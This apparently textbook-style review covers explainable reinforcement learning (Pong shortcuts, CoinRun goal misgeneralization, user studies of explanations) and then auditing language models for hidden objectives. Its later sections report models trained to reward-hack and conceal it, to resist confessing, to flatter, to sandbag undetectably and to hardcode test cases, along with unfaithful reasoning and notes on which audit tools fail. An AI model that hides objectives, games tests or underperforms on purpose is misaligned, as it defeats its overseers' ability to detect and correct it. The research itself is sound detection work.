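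IMPALA was an exception, as its score fell by only 3 points and the 95% intervals for its two scores overlap. It was a weaker player in the ordinary game, but it evidently doesn't depend on the enemy's movement as the others do. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method makes it more robust, but they did not test which part of the method matters. IMPALA's network might also matter. The main text describes PPO's network as simpler and standard, while the appendix describes it as similar to IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, IMPALA's type of network is not enough to prevent the shortcut.

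### Removing the enemy from the inputs

Delfosse and colleagues then removed the enemy from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained it, so the new agent could not use the shortcut. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play when the enemy was invisible, mostly by hitting steep shots that are hard to return. The original SCoBot's score of 17.2 was too close to distinguish the two agents, so testing them only on the ordinary game would have given no reason to prefer the repaired one.

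A pixel-based network has no separate enemy input that a developer can delete. However, the researchers also report that SCoBots didn't rely on the enemy when they earned an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball. This could plausibly work for a pixel-based network too, because only the reward calculation needs the ball's coordinates. The extra reward also speeds up early learning. At the start of training, an agent hit a winning shot about once every 820 steps with it and about once every 2,200 steps without it.

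Using SCoBots outside a game would require a way to find objects in images. Grandien and colleagues replaced the positions from the game's memory with a learned object detector, and the decision tree with a set of if-then rules. In ordinary Pong, their best version scored 14.4 with a reduced set of inputs, while a version with the full set scored −7.6. They acknowledge that the rules are hard to read because there are many, their conditions are long, and several can apply at once and recommend different actions. A reader might easily miss the shortcut in such a policy, even though every input has a name.

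### What happens inside the pixel-based network

The changed games show that the pixel-based agents depend on the enemy's movement, but not how their networks turn an image into an action. At least three explanations fit the results:

- The network never works out the ball's height while the ball is approaching.
- It works out both heights but uses only the enemy's to move its paddle.
- It uses the enemy's height to help find the ball in the image.

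Probes could help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could train one probe to read the ball's height from the activations and another to read the enemy's. Like probes for the robot's sign and wet floor, the two would be almost interchangeable in ordinary Pong, so the researcher would need frames in which the enemy stands still. If the researcher could predict the ball's height much better from the activations than from the enemy's position, the first explanation would be unlikely.

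Editing the activations could then show which information the network uses. The researcher would keep the image the same but change the activations to represent a higher enemy. If the agent moved its paddle up, but did not respond to a similar edit for the ball, that would favour the second explanation. The answer would affect how to fix the agent. If the network already represents the ball's height, retraining only its last layers might be enough. Otherwise, it would have to learn to find the ball.

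Delfosse and colleagues and Blüml and colleagues studied the pixel-based networks by measuring their scores in modified games, and the 2024 study also used saliency maps. Neither group did either kind of experiment. Comparing the IMPALA and PPO networks would be a good place to start, since one of them seems to have avoided the shortcut.

### Failures in other games

Blüml and colleagues also changed 16 other Atari games, mostly to make them easier or to alter only their appearance. In a comparison of 15 games, including Pong, people scored higher in 13 after the changes. Even IMPALA, the most robust pixel-based agent, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. The researchers conclude that deep RL agents consistently learn shortcuts.

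The Pong result supports this conclusion better than some of the others. When the researchers coloured the player's boxer red in a boxing game, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1. The network may have stopped recognizing its own boxer, which is a serious weakness but doesn't show what determines when it punches. In Pong, the tree had suggested a specific cue, which the researchers could change without altering how the objects looked.

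A bad reward can cause a similar drop. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captured joey, but agents can earn more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The agent had probably learned to do what the reward encouraged, and its main source of points was gone. Delfosse and colleagues fixed this problem in SCoBots by adding a reward for moving towards the joey, and the agents then completed the level.

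In a well-known case, researchers found a shortcut in the platform game CoinRun by changing the environment. The agent is supposed to reach a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When Langosco and others moved the coin in 2022, trained agents ignored it and headed for the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It can be harder to notice than the Pong shortcut because the CoinRun agent still gets through the level skilfully, whereas the Pong agent misses the ball. Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't seeking it, but didn't identify the agent's actual goal. The agent could have been trying to reach the end of the level or just to keep moving right, and distinguishing the two would require a level that doesn't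 end on the right.

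## Testing explanations with people

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut by tracing a decision through a tree they had trained. They knew the game, the features and the training method, so their success doesn't show that anyone else would have spotted the shortcut in the same tree. Testing that requires giving the tree to other people and seeing whether they find the shortcut.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) want researchers to measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to affect what people do. They complain that the XRL researchers who do test explanations with people usually ask for opinions, such as how well participants feel they understand the agent.

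### Planning a study

Suppose the delivery robot's makers want to know whether the explanation "it takes the long way when it sees a sign" helps the staff who work alongside the robot. They first have to decide which task the explanation should help with. Staff choose when to send the robot and when to carry a load themselves, so the study should measure those choices. An explanation that helps developers find faults may be no use to the staff.

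A control group should do the same task after watching the same clips for the same time, but without the explanation. Otherwise, researchers can't tell how much people learned from the explanation and how much they would have guessed anyway. Gyevnar and Towers recommend a "no explanation" condition in every study, and suggest that it could include a plain description of the agent's next action. A stricter control is a *placebic* explanation, which sounds like a reason but contains no useful information, such as "It took the long way because its network preferred that route."

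Comprehension checks identify participants who misunderstood the instructions. Every group needs the same checks, because removing careless participants from only one group makes that group's results look better. The Pac-Man study of GANterfactual-RL may have had this problem.

The makers should also make sure the test includes at least some forks with a sign but no water, or water but no sign, as when checking the sign and floor rules against the robot.

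### What to measure

Gyevnar and Towers list the main objective measures and their weaknesses. The questions here are about the delivery robot.

| Measure | Question or task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will the robot go? | Can be easy to guess, and explains little about long episodes |
| Goal | Which of these goals is it pursuing? | Requires a separately trained agent for each goal |
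| Sub-goal | What is it trying to do over the next few steps? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Effect of a change | What would make it take the other route? | The smallest change is expensive to compute |
| Team score | Deliver as much as possible together | A team can do well without any explanation |
| Conflict | Avoid getting in each other's way | Hard to measure |
| Time taken | Any of the above, against the clock | Very noisy |

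The measure also limits which explanations a study can test. If an explanation states the agent's next action, participants asked to predict that action can copy it. Counterfactual states similarly reveal the answer when participants are asked what would change the action. Researchers who want to compare several kinds of explanation therefore need a question that none of them answers directly.

Studies have usually asked people to predict the agent's next action, as in the StarCraft II study in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. *ReShap* (2026) uses a version of this task in which people work out the action by hand from a readable policy. This tests whether they can apply the policy's rules, which they need to do to understand it, but they can pass without noticing anything wrong with the policy.

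Gyevnar and Towers would keep self-reports as a supplement, partly because people's opinions affect whether they adopt an explanation. Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy can also reveal when an explanation has left them with strong but false beliefs about the agent. This failure is dangerous, and it may leave them worse off than people who had no explanation.

Because user studies are expensive, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring a policy's running time and memory use as a proxy for how easily a person could work through it. This may be a reasonable way to compare the complexity of two programs, but it would give the sign rule and the floor rule the same score, even though only one of them would prepare the staff for a leak.

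### Saliency maps and reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports a study of 124 students, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. Each time, participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on whether they mentioned four basic concepts, worth 25% each.

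Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group ($p$ = 0.005). The two groups with reward bars, taken together, also scored significantly higher than the two without them ($p$ = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result ($p$ = 0.086). Both of these combined comparisons include the group that saw both explanations, so neither shows that one explanation works by itself.

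The reward bars helped some people find a real fault in the agent, which predicted penalties for damaging its allies even when it attacked enemies. All eight participants who noticed this had seen reward bars. The agent had learned its values with Sarsa, so those values reflected the random attacks on allies that it made while exploring in training. Juozapaitis and colleagues rejected Sarsa for explanations because of this same problem.

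The scoring may have favoured the bars, though. One of the four concepts was that the agent tries to maximize its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this concept, 36 had seen the bars, and some of them may have been repeating that description.

The results for predictions were much less clear. At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of saving an ally, every group did poorly. At three other points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. In one of these cases, a control participant correctly predicted an attack on the weakest enemy, while people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen.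 The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

The people who described the agent best were therefore sometimes the worst at predicting its actions. A study that measured only description or only prediction would not have shown this.

### Reward bars with selected examples

Septon and colleagues tested whether reward bars work better with well-chosen examples. Participants saw states selected either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. They judged which of two rewards an agent favored, if either, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. Everyone had to pass a quiz first. After the researchers excluded people who failed an attention question or finished too quickly, 127 people remained in a driving study and 159 in a Pac-Man study.

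Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, where people without bars did better with its clips than with random ones. Overall, adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference.

HIGHLIGHTS may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People compared these two rewards correctly 55% of the time with both HIGHLIGHTS and bars, 44% with bars and random states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with neither. The confidence intervals for 55% and 44% overlap considerably. The clips seem to have misled people who had no bars, since guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time.

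The task suited the bars very well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because it asked people which reward the agent prefers. In the Pac-Man study, the researchers even used the agents' Q-values, along with their actions, to decide the right answers. The driving result is more convincing because its right answers came from the rewards used in training. In both studies, however, people with bars saw still images and people without them saw videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups.

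### Working with a flawed teammate

A study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to how people would use an explanation. The researchers tested CAMEL, a system that gives causal explanations, in a small game based on StarCraft II. The player defends a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three enemies, and can let an AI helper control one of the groups. The team earns points for surviving marines and for the condition of a supply depot.

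The researchers designed the helpers to fail in about a third of the waves. One helper, for instance, stopped attacking and just walked towards the enemies when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. These failures gave participants a reason to learn when to use the helper. Because the researchers had designed the failures, they also knew what a correct explanation had to reveal, which they rarely would with an ordinary trained agent.

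Participants played first alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after using CAMEL. Their mental models and team scores improved after the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement before that. Participants got better at choosing when to use the helper. They also changed how they played, for example by using their own marines to draw enemies out of the quadrant where the helper would fail. This required understanding what would change the helper's behaviour, so it is better evidence of understanding than a rating would be.

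It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the explanations, because everyone received them last, after more practice with the game. An experimenter also led participants through a tutorial and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them, so the study tested the explanations and the teaching together. Druce and colleagues do not give the number of participants or the size of the effects in their text, and refer to another publication for the full findings.

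The observations of participants are still useful. Many participants described the helper as if it were a person, saying that it was scared of big enemies or felt overwhelmed. Some understood the correct explanation but rejected it because a human would never fail that way. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation was faithful but implausible to them.

An explanation can also fail because the agent has no general strategy to explain. Before the StarCraft II study, Druce and colleagues tried to explain an agent that played Amidar, but their system produced no sensible explanations. When they removed enemies or moved the player, the agent's score fell sharply, and they concluded that it had memorized good actions for familiar situations. They call its actions "fundamentally unexplainable". That seems too strong, because memorization is itself an explanation, and a useful one for anyone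 deciding whether to rely on the agent.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of explanation on the same task in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. For each question, participants saw a game state and an explanation, then chose which of the four goals they thought the agent was pursuing.

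The explanations were:

- *Training clips*, videos of what the agent did in a similar situation during training.
- *Predicted rewards*, a chart and short text showing the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps.
- *Action descriptions*, a sentence about the agent's next action.
- *Saliency maps*, made with a method called SARFA, which highlight what most influenced the next action.

The 100 participants each answered four questions per method and rated their confidence in each answer. They also rated from 1 to 5 how well each kind of explanation helped them understand the goal.

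| Explanation | Correct | Answers rated "confident" or "very confident" | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training clips | 53.0% | 68% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 3.01 |
| Action descriptions | 28.7% | 55% | 3.50 |
| Saliency maps | 22.5% | 47% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People felt they understood action descriptions almost as well as training clips, but they were right far less often with action descriptions. They rated predicted rewards lowest, although these came second for accuracy. With action descriptions, "very confident" answers were right only 20.8% of the time. Confidence was more informative for training clips, where accuracy rose from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones.

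Saliency maps led people to misidentify the agents' goals, and the most common answer was wrong for every agent. Towers and colleagues suggest that the objects people consider important for a given goal differ from those that matter to the network, so people draw the wrong conclusion from a highlighted object.

### How precise the percentages are

Each method received 400 answers. If they were independent and everyone guessed, the standard error would be

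$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{400}} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. Scores from pure guessing would then fall between roughly 21% and 29% in 95% of studies. Training clips and predicted rewards are above this range, while action descriptions and saliency maps are inside it.

The answers are not independent, however. Each person answered four questions about each method, and someone who finds a method easy to follow will probably get several of them right. Each question also went to five people, so one unusually clear clip could produce five correct answers. A standard correction multiplies the variance by

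$$1 + 3\rho_{\text{person}} + 4\rho_{\text{question}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{person}}$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, and $\rho_{\text{question}}$ is the correlation between two people's answers to the same question. If these were 0.1 and 0.2, the variance would be 2.1 times as large and the standard error would rise to about 3.1 points. Predicted rewards would still be about three standard errors above chance.

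The published counts show some of this clustering. For training clips, they imply that 9 people got no questions right, 24 got one, 23 got two, 33 got three and 11 got all four. If the answers were independent, about 37 people would have got exactly two right. The wider spread corresponds to a $\rho_{\text{person}}$ of about 0.12. The counts for the other methods show little clustering, and none of the counts show how much the questions varied in difficulty. The questions about all four agents used the same 20 game states, so an unusual state could affect several questions.

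A more serious problem is that one easy goal accounts for most of the success of predicted rewards. People identified the agent that wanted to lose a life 50.5% of the time, which leaves an average for the other three goals of

$$\frac{4 \times 34.9 - 50.5}{3} \approx 29.7\%.$$

Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so it could be identified from the minus signs alone. Someone who did this every time and guessed among the other three goals in the remaining questions would score 100% on one goal and 33% on each of the others, or 50% overall. Participants scored lower than this on every goal and overall, so there is no evidence that the charts helped them tell the other three goals apart.

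With action descriptions, people also scored high on one goal, surviving, at 46.5%. This is probably because they favored that answer. They chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions (36%), so they would have been right about 36% of the time for that agent even if they had ignored the descriptions.

Towers and colleagues had no group that saw only the game state. Action descriptions are close to the "no explanation" condition that Gyevnar and Towers suggest, and training clips beat them by 24 points. But the clips show the agent playing, so an ordinary gameplay video of the same length would be a fairer control. If that video worked equally well, selecting similar situations from training would have added nothing.

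The study was meant to imitate debugging, but the participants were members of the public, and developers who understand rewards might do much better with the charts. Participants took a median of 14 minutes for the whole survey, and some said they found the task or the explanations confusing. The survey began with comprehension questions but had no attention checks later. Towers and colleagues would ask more questions per method if they repeated the study.

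### Satisfaction is a different result

Two studies of explainable AI outside reinforcement learning used placebic explanations to separate satisfaction from usefulness. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), an AI system advised people on an optimization problem about US Social Security. Test scores identified actionable explanations better than satisfaction ratings did, and participants were also satisfied with placebic explanations. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports that actionable explanations significantly improved performance, although some comparisons with no explanation were not significant. None of the subjective ratings differed significantly between people given actionable explanations, placebic explanations or no explanation.

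Ratings and performance do sometimes agree. Boggess and colleagues found that their explanations of agent teams improved people's predictions and also received higher ratings. But a researcher who collects only ratings can't tell whether they match performance.

### Have people tested mechanistic findings?

Researchers usually test mechanistic findings on the agent alone. Bush and colleagues, for example, use probes and interventions to support their claim about the Sokoban agent's plan. This is the right evidence for a claim about the network, and asking people whether they found the plan convincing would not strengthen it. But these tests don't show whether knowing about the plan would help anyone predict or supervise the agent.

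One exception is *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which tested whether chess grandmasters could learn concepts from inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the network's activations along the line it preferred, $z^+$, with those along a worse line, $z^-$, and looked for a direction $v$ that separated them:

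$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z^+_t \ge v \cdot z^-_t \text{ at every step } t.$$

Minimizing $\|v\|_1$ makes most of the entries in $v$ zero. Each direction $v$ was a candidate concept. The researchers discarded 97.6% of the candidates because an earlier version of the network could not learn them from examples, then removed 27.1% of the remainder because they did not seem new compared with human play.

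Four grandmasters each solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new ones. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44% (a gain of one puzzle). Each grandmaster had 12 or 16 puzzles each time, so together they solved 13 of 52 before studying the continuations and 24 of 52 afterwards.

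This is encouraging, but the test had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The researchers did have a suitable control when they taught the other network, which learned less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept. They could have given some of the grandmasters random positions too.

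The grandmasters also saw only positions and recommended moves, not the directions or the activations. This material was much like a HIGHLIGHTS summary, except that the study chose examples using the network's activations instead of its Q-values. The study therefore suggests that internal analysis can help select good teaching material, but it did not test whether explaining the network's computation helps people.

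A study of the Sokoban agent could test whether seeing the agent's plan helps people predict its behavior. One group would see the plan decoded from the network, drawn as arrows on the board, and a control group would see only the board. Participants could predict whether the agent will solve the level, or which obstacle would make it change its plan. Predicting the next push would be too easy, since the arrows show it.

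### Useful to people and faithful to the agent

Suppose the delivery robot's makers tell one group of staff that it watches for signs and another that it watches for water. On ordinary days, both groups will predict its route perfectly. If the study includes no leaks, the two explanations will look equally useful, and both will look much better than no explanation. The water explanation may get higher ratings because it is more plausible.

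When a pipe leaks, staff who know about the sign can put one beside the puddle, so the robot takes the long way. Staff who believe the robot can detect water have no reason to intervene. The team score reveals the false explanation only because the study includes a leak and lets people act on what they believe.

A faithful explanation can also be useless. A list of the channels and weights that connect the sign to the robot's choice could be accurate but no help to staff, although a developer might use it to repair the network. If participants performed badly with this list, the makers would learn that they had chosen the wrong format or audience, but the list could still be accurate.

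Neither test can replace the other. Removing the sign and watching the robot shows whether the explanation is true of the agent, which a user study can't show, however satisfied or successful its participants are. If the makers do this first, they also have the correct answers for the user study, including for the forks where the true explanation and a plausible false one predict different routes.

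## Finding hidden objectives in language models

Developers of language models often don't know exactly what they reward, unlike the delivery robot's makers, who chose the numbers themselves. They commonly train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model outputs a single score, and nobody has written down what raises it. The language model is a policy whose state is the conversation so far and whose actions are pieces of text. A decision tree over named features is rarely useful for describing a policy that writes essays and computer programs.

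A reward model may give higher scores for traits nobody intended to reward, such as length or flattery. Researchers have looked for such hidden objectives in the reward, in the language model's behaviour and inside its network.

### Recovering objectives from a learned reward

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, split a learned reward into objectives stated in words. Their method, Obj-Disco, approximates the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as a weighted sum,

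$$r(x,y) \approx \sum_n w_n\, r_n(x,y),$$

where each $r_n$ is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives the response for one objective, such as "increase response length and verbosity". The method builds the list one objective at a time:

1. Collect responses to the same prompts from several versions of the model, saved at different points in training.
2. Find the prompts for which the current list predicts the reward worst.
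3. Show another language model how the responses to these prompts changed during training, and ask it to propose objectives that explain the change.
4. Pick the proposal that most reduces the prediction error.
5. Keep it only if other language models give similar scores when they read its description, and if its average score follows a simple trend over training.
6. Repeat until the list is long enough.

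In one case study, the researchers trained a model with a public reward model for helpfulness. The objectives that one run of Obj-Disco found included practical detail (weight 0.35), length (0.27) and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). The researchers read samples from the trained model to confirm that this permissiveness was real.

Obj-Disco's results vary between runs. It found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs, so a developer who ran it once would have had about a 41% chance of missing the problem. Another run listed "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities" as an objective, which suggests the opposite.

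Chen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by replacing a misaligned objective with one that discouraged harmful advice and retraining the model. They then ran Obj-Disco ten more times, and no run found a misaligned objective. If the problem had remained just as easy to detect, the probability of ten misses in a row would have been about 0.01%, so the fix probably had some effect.

### How well the objectives reproduce the reward

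Chen and colleagues measured fidelity by training a new model on the recovered objectives and scoring its responses with the original reward. *Model-Fit* is the new model's average reward divided by that of the model trained on the original reward. Obj-Disco was the only method they tested that consistently exceeded 90%, both with public reward models and with rewards they built from three known objectives.

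This figure overstates how much of the improvement from training was recovered, because it doesn't subtract the reward the model earned before training. Suppose the untrained model averages 0.60 and the fully trained one 0.80. A model that reaches 0.72 has a Model-Fit of 90% but only 60% of the improvement. Model-Fit also measures return, and as VIPER's trees showed, a policy can earn nearly the same return while acting differently. If detailed answers are usually long, a model trained on "detail" and one trained on "length" could both score highly.

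In a study with 20 people, each participant saw how responses to four prompts changed during training and chose which of four objectives best described the change. The prompts were either random or chosen by Obj-Disco to show the trend clearly on varied topics. Across 400 judgments, participants were right 39.9% of the time with the chosen examples and 25.5% with random ones (guessing would give 25%). Some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable, since a language model wrote the false options after reading the same responses. The study also counted Obj-Disco's objective as correct, so it tested the examples, not whether the objective had shaped the model.

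Another study came closer to testing that. Sixteen people chose which of four responses was most similar to one from the original trained model. They picked the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, the best alternative method's response 27.1% of the time and the untrained model's 20.6% of the time.

### Compared with a reward designed in parts

When a designer splits a reward into parts in advance, the parts add up to it exactly, and an agent with one Q-function per part chooses actions using the sum of those Q-functions. The parts Obj-Disco finds add up to the reward only approximately. They describe the reward for a finished response rather than expected future reward, and the language model need not represent any of them when it generates text.

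Obj-Disco's advantage is that it can find objectives nobody thought to list. Chen and colleagues tested this by restricting it to fixed lists. It found a misaligned objective in 23.5% of runs with a list of three, 44.1% with a list of 15, and 58.8% with the full method, though the difference between the last two was not significant ($p$ = 0.33). Chen and colleagues call the longer list manually curated, but their appendix describes a list proposed by a language model that had seen samples of the training. Such a list may be better than one a developer would write beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how much a good list prepared in advance would miss.

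Obj-Disco also needs the reward and several saved versions of the model. Outsiders can rarely use it because they usually have only the finished model.

### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one group plants an objective or behaviour in a model and others try to find it. In 2025, Marks and others ran a game with a model they had trained to pursue *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Because the successful teams had both, the result can't show how much internal tools contributed by themselves. A team also can't replay the game once it knows the answer.

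Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator instead of teams, and 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

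| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the varied prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's behaviour, and they helped only when a separate language model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. The five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest models, which were trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confession. With the stronger method, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest models, trained on conversations with the stronger method, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1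 points.

The investigator often failed to use good evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found active features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. The honesty edit also made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might well do better.

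The comparison may also have favoured the behavioural tools. Three of the internal tools read activations from only 50 generic prompts. One planted behaviour was to give only praise to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and generic prompts would probably not have triggered it. No internal tool helped find this behaviour, but having the model write users' messages revealed it in 29 of 32 runs. Many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which exposed the behaviour.

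Behavioural tools are not always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and others in which models that deliberately underperformed on tests could not be identified from their behaviour alone.

### When the model explains itself falsely

A model may reveal its own rule when asked, which makes any tool used alongside the question seem effective. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to follow known decision trees over ten named fields, such as a car's colour and price. They also trained some models to explain their real rule and others to describe a false one that used different fields. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted the model's other decisions.

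| Added to the ten decisions | No training to explain | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Search over decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

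Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each field affects the decision. It and a simpler gradient method were the only internal tools that reliably helped. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but about 2% or less for the autoencoder features and other readings of the activations. These other tools' scores mostly reflected which fields were in the input, whether or not the model used them. Similarly, a probe may read "wet floor" from the delivery robot's network even if the robot doesn't use that information.

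The method in the last row of the table needs no access to the network. It takes a vote among decision trees that fit the ten decisions, and it did about as well as relevance patching when explanations were false. It relied on the fact that the rule was a tree, which usually isn't known in advance. Still, the result suggests that access to the network's internals helped little more here than a good guess about the form of the rule.

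### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to read from a network. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that narrow training can leave traces that don't fit the conversation. For example, if a model has learned to hide a secret word, an investigator can look for concepts that are active in the network but absent from the prompt. *AuditBench* found large differences between training methods, and Karvonen and colleagues cite *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) as further evidence that results depend on how researchers plant the behaviour.

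The researchers therefore collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and tested the causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misread a function named randomNum(max, min), which does not return numbers between "max" and "min" as the input names suggest. Gemma stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The names had misled it, much as the warning sign misleads the delivery robot.

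An AI investigator then read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. This held for both studied models and for investigator models from three companies. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

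Supporters of internal tools could reply that these tools are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. The study of the Sokoban agent's kernels is a good example, since its explanation of the agent's short routes would have been hard to guess. But Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an internal tool had suggested why a language model behaved oddly, and reported that another language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

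The test did not allow investigators to change activations, because that would be close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Its results therefore do not count against interventions, which produced most of the strong evidence about game agents.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Training shapes this reasoning, just as it shapes the answers, and a model can reach its answer in a different way from the one it describes. Researchers therefore have to test the reasoning like any other explanation.

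A common test is to ask a question with a hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and then without it. If the answer changes but the reasoning never mentioned the hint, the reasoning left out a cause of the answer. Other tests make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step and check whether the answer changes. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) indicates that a result from one kind of hint may not hold for another.

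Training can improve the scores, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure may not transfer to others. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a method gained 35 points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general questions.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. The models improved a lot, even on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes equally well. The original models had apparently learned facts about their behaviour that any observer could learn, so the results gave no evidence of introspection.

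### What carries over from game agents

Changing the suspected cue to see whether the behaviour changes, the most useful lesson from Pong, also works for language models. It is often easier than in Pong, because renaming a variable in a prompt produces an ordinary prompt, while hiding a paddle produces a strange image. Language models can also contain information that they don't use. Plausible false explanations are a danger here too, and in *Pando* they left the investigator slightly worse off than no explanation.

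Researchers found the Sokoban agent's plan inside its network, but it is much less clear whether they can find an objective inside a language model. *AuditBench* and *Pando* planted behaviours with examples and documents rather than reward, and many of those behaviours, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on, are habits rather than goals. None of these tests located an objective in the network and then changed it to see whether the model would pursue something else. Obj-Disco studied models trained by reward but did not examine their internals. A researcher could take an objective it recovers, such as permissiveness about illegal acts, find activations that seem to represent it, and suppress them to see whether only that behaviour disappears.
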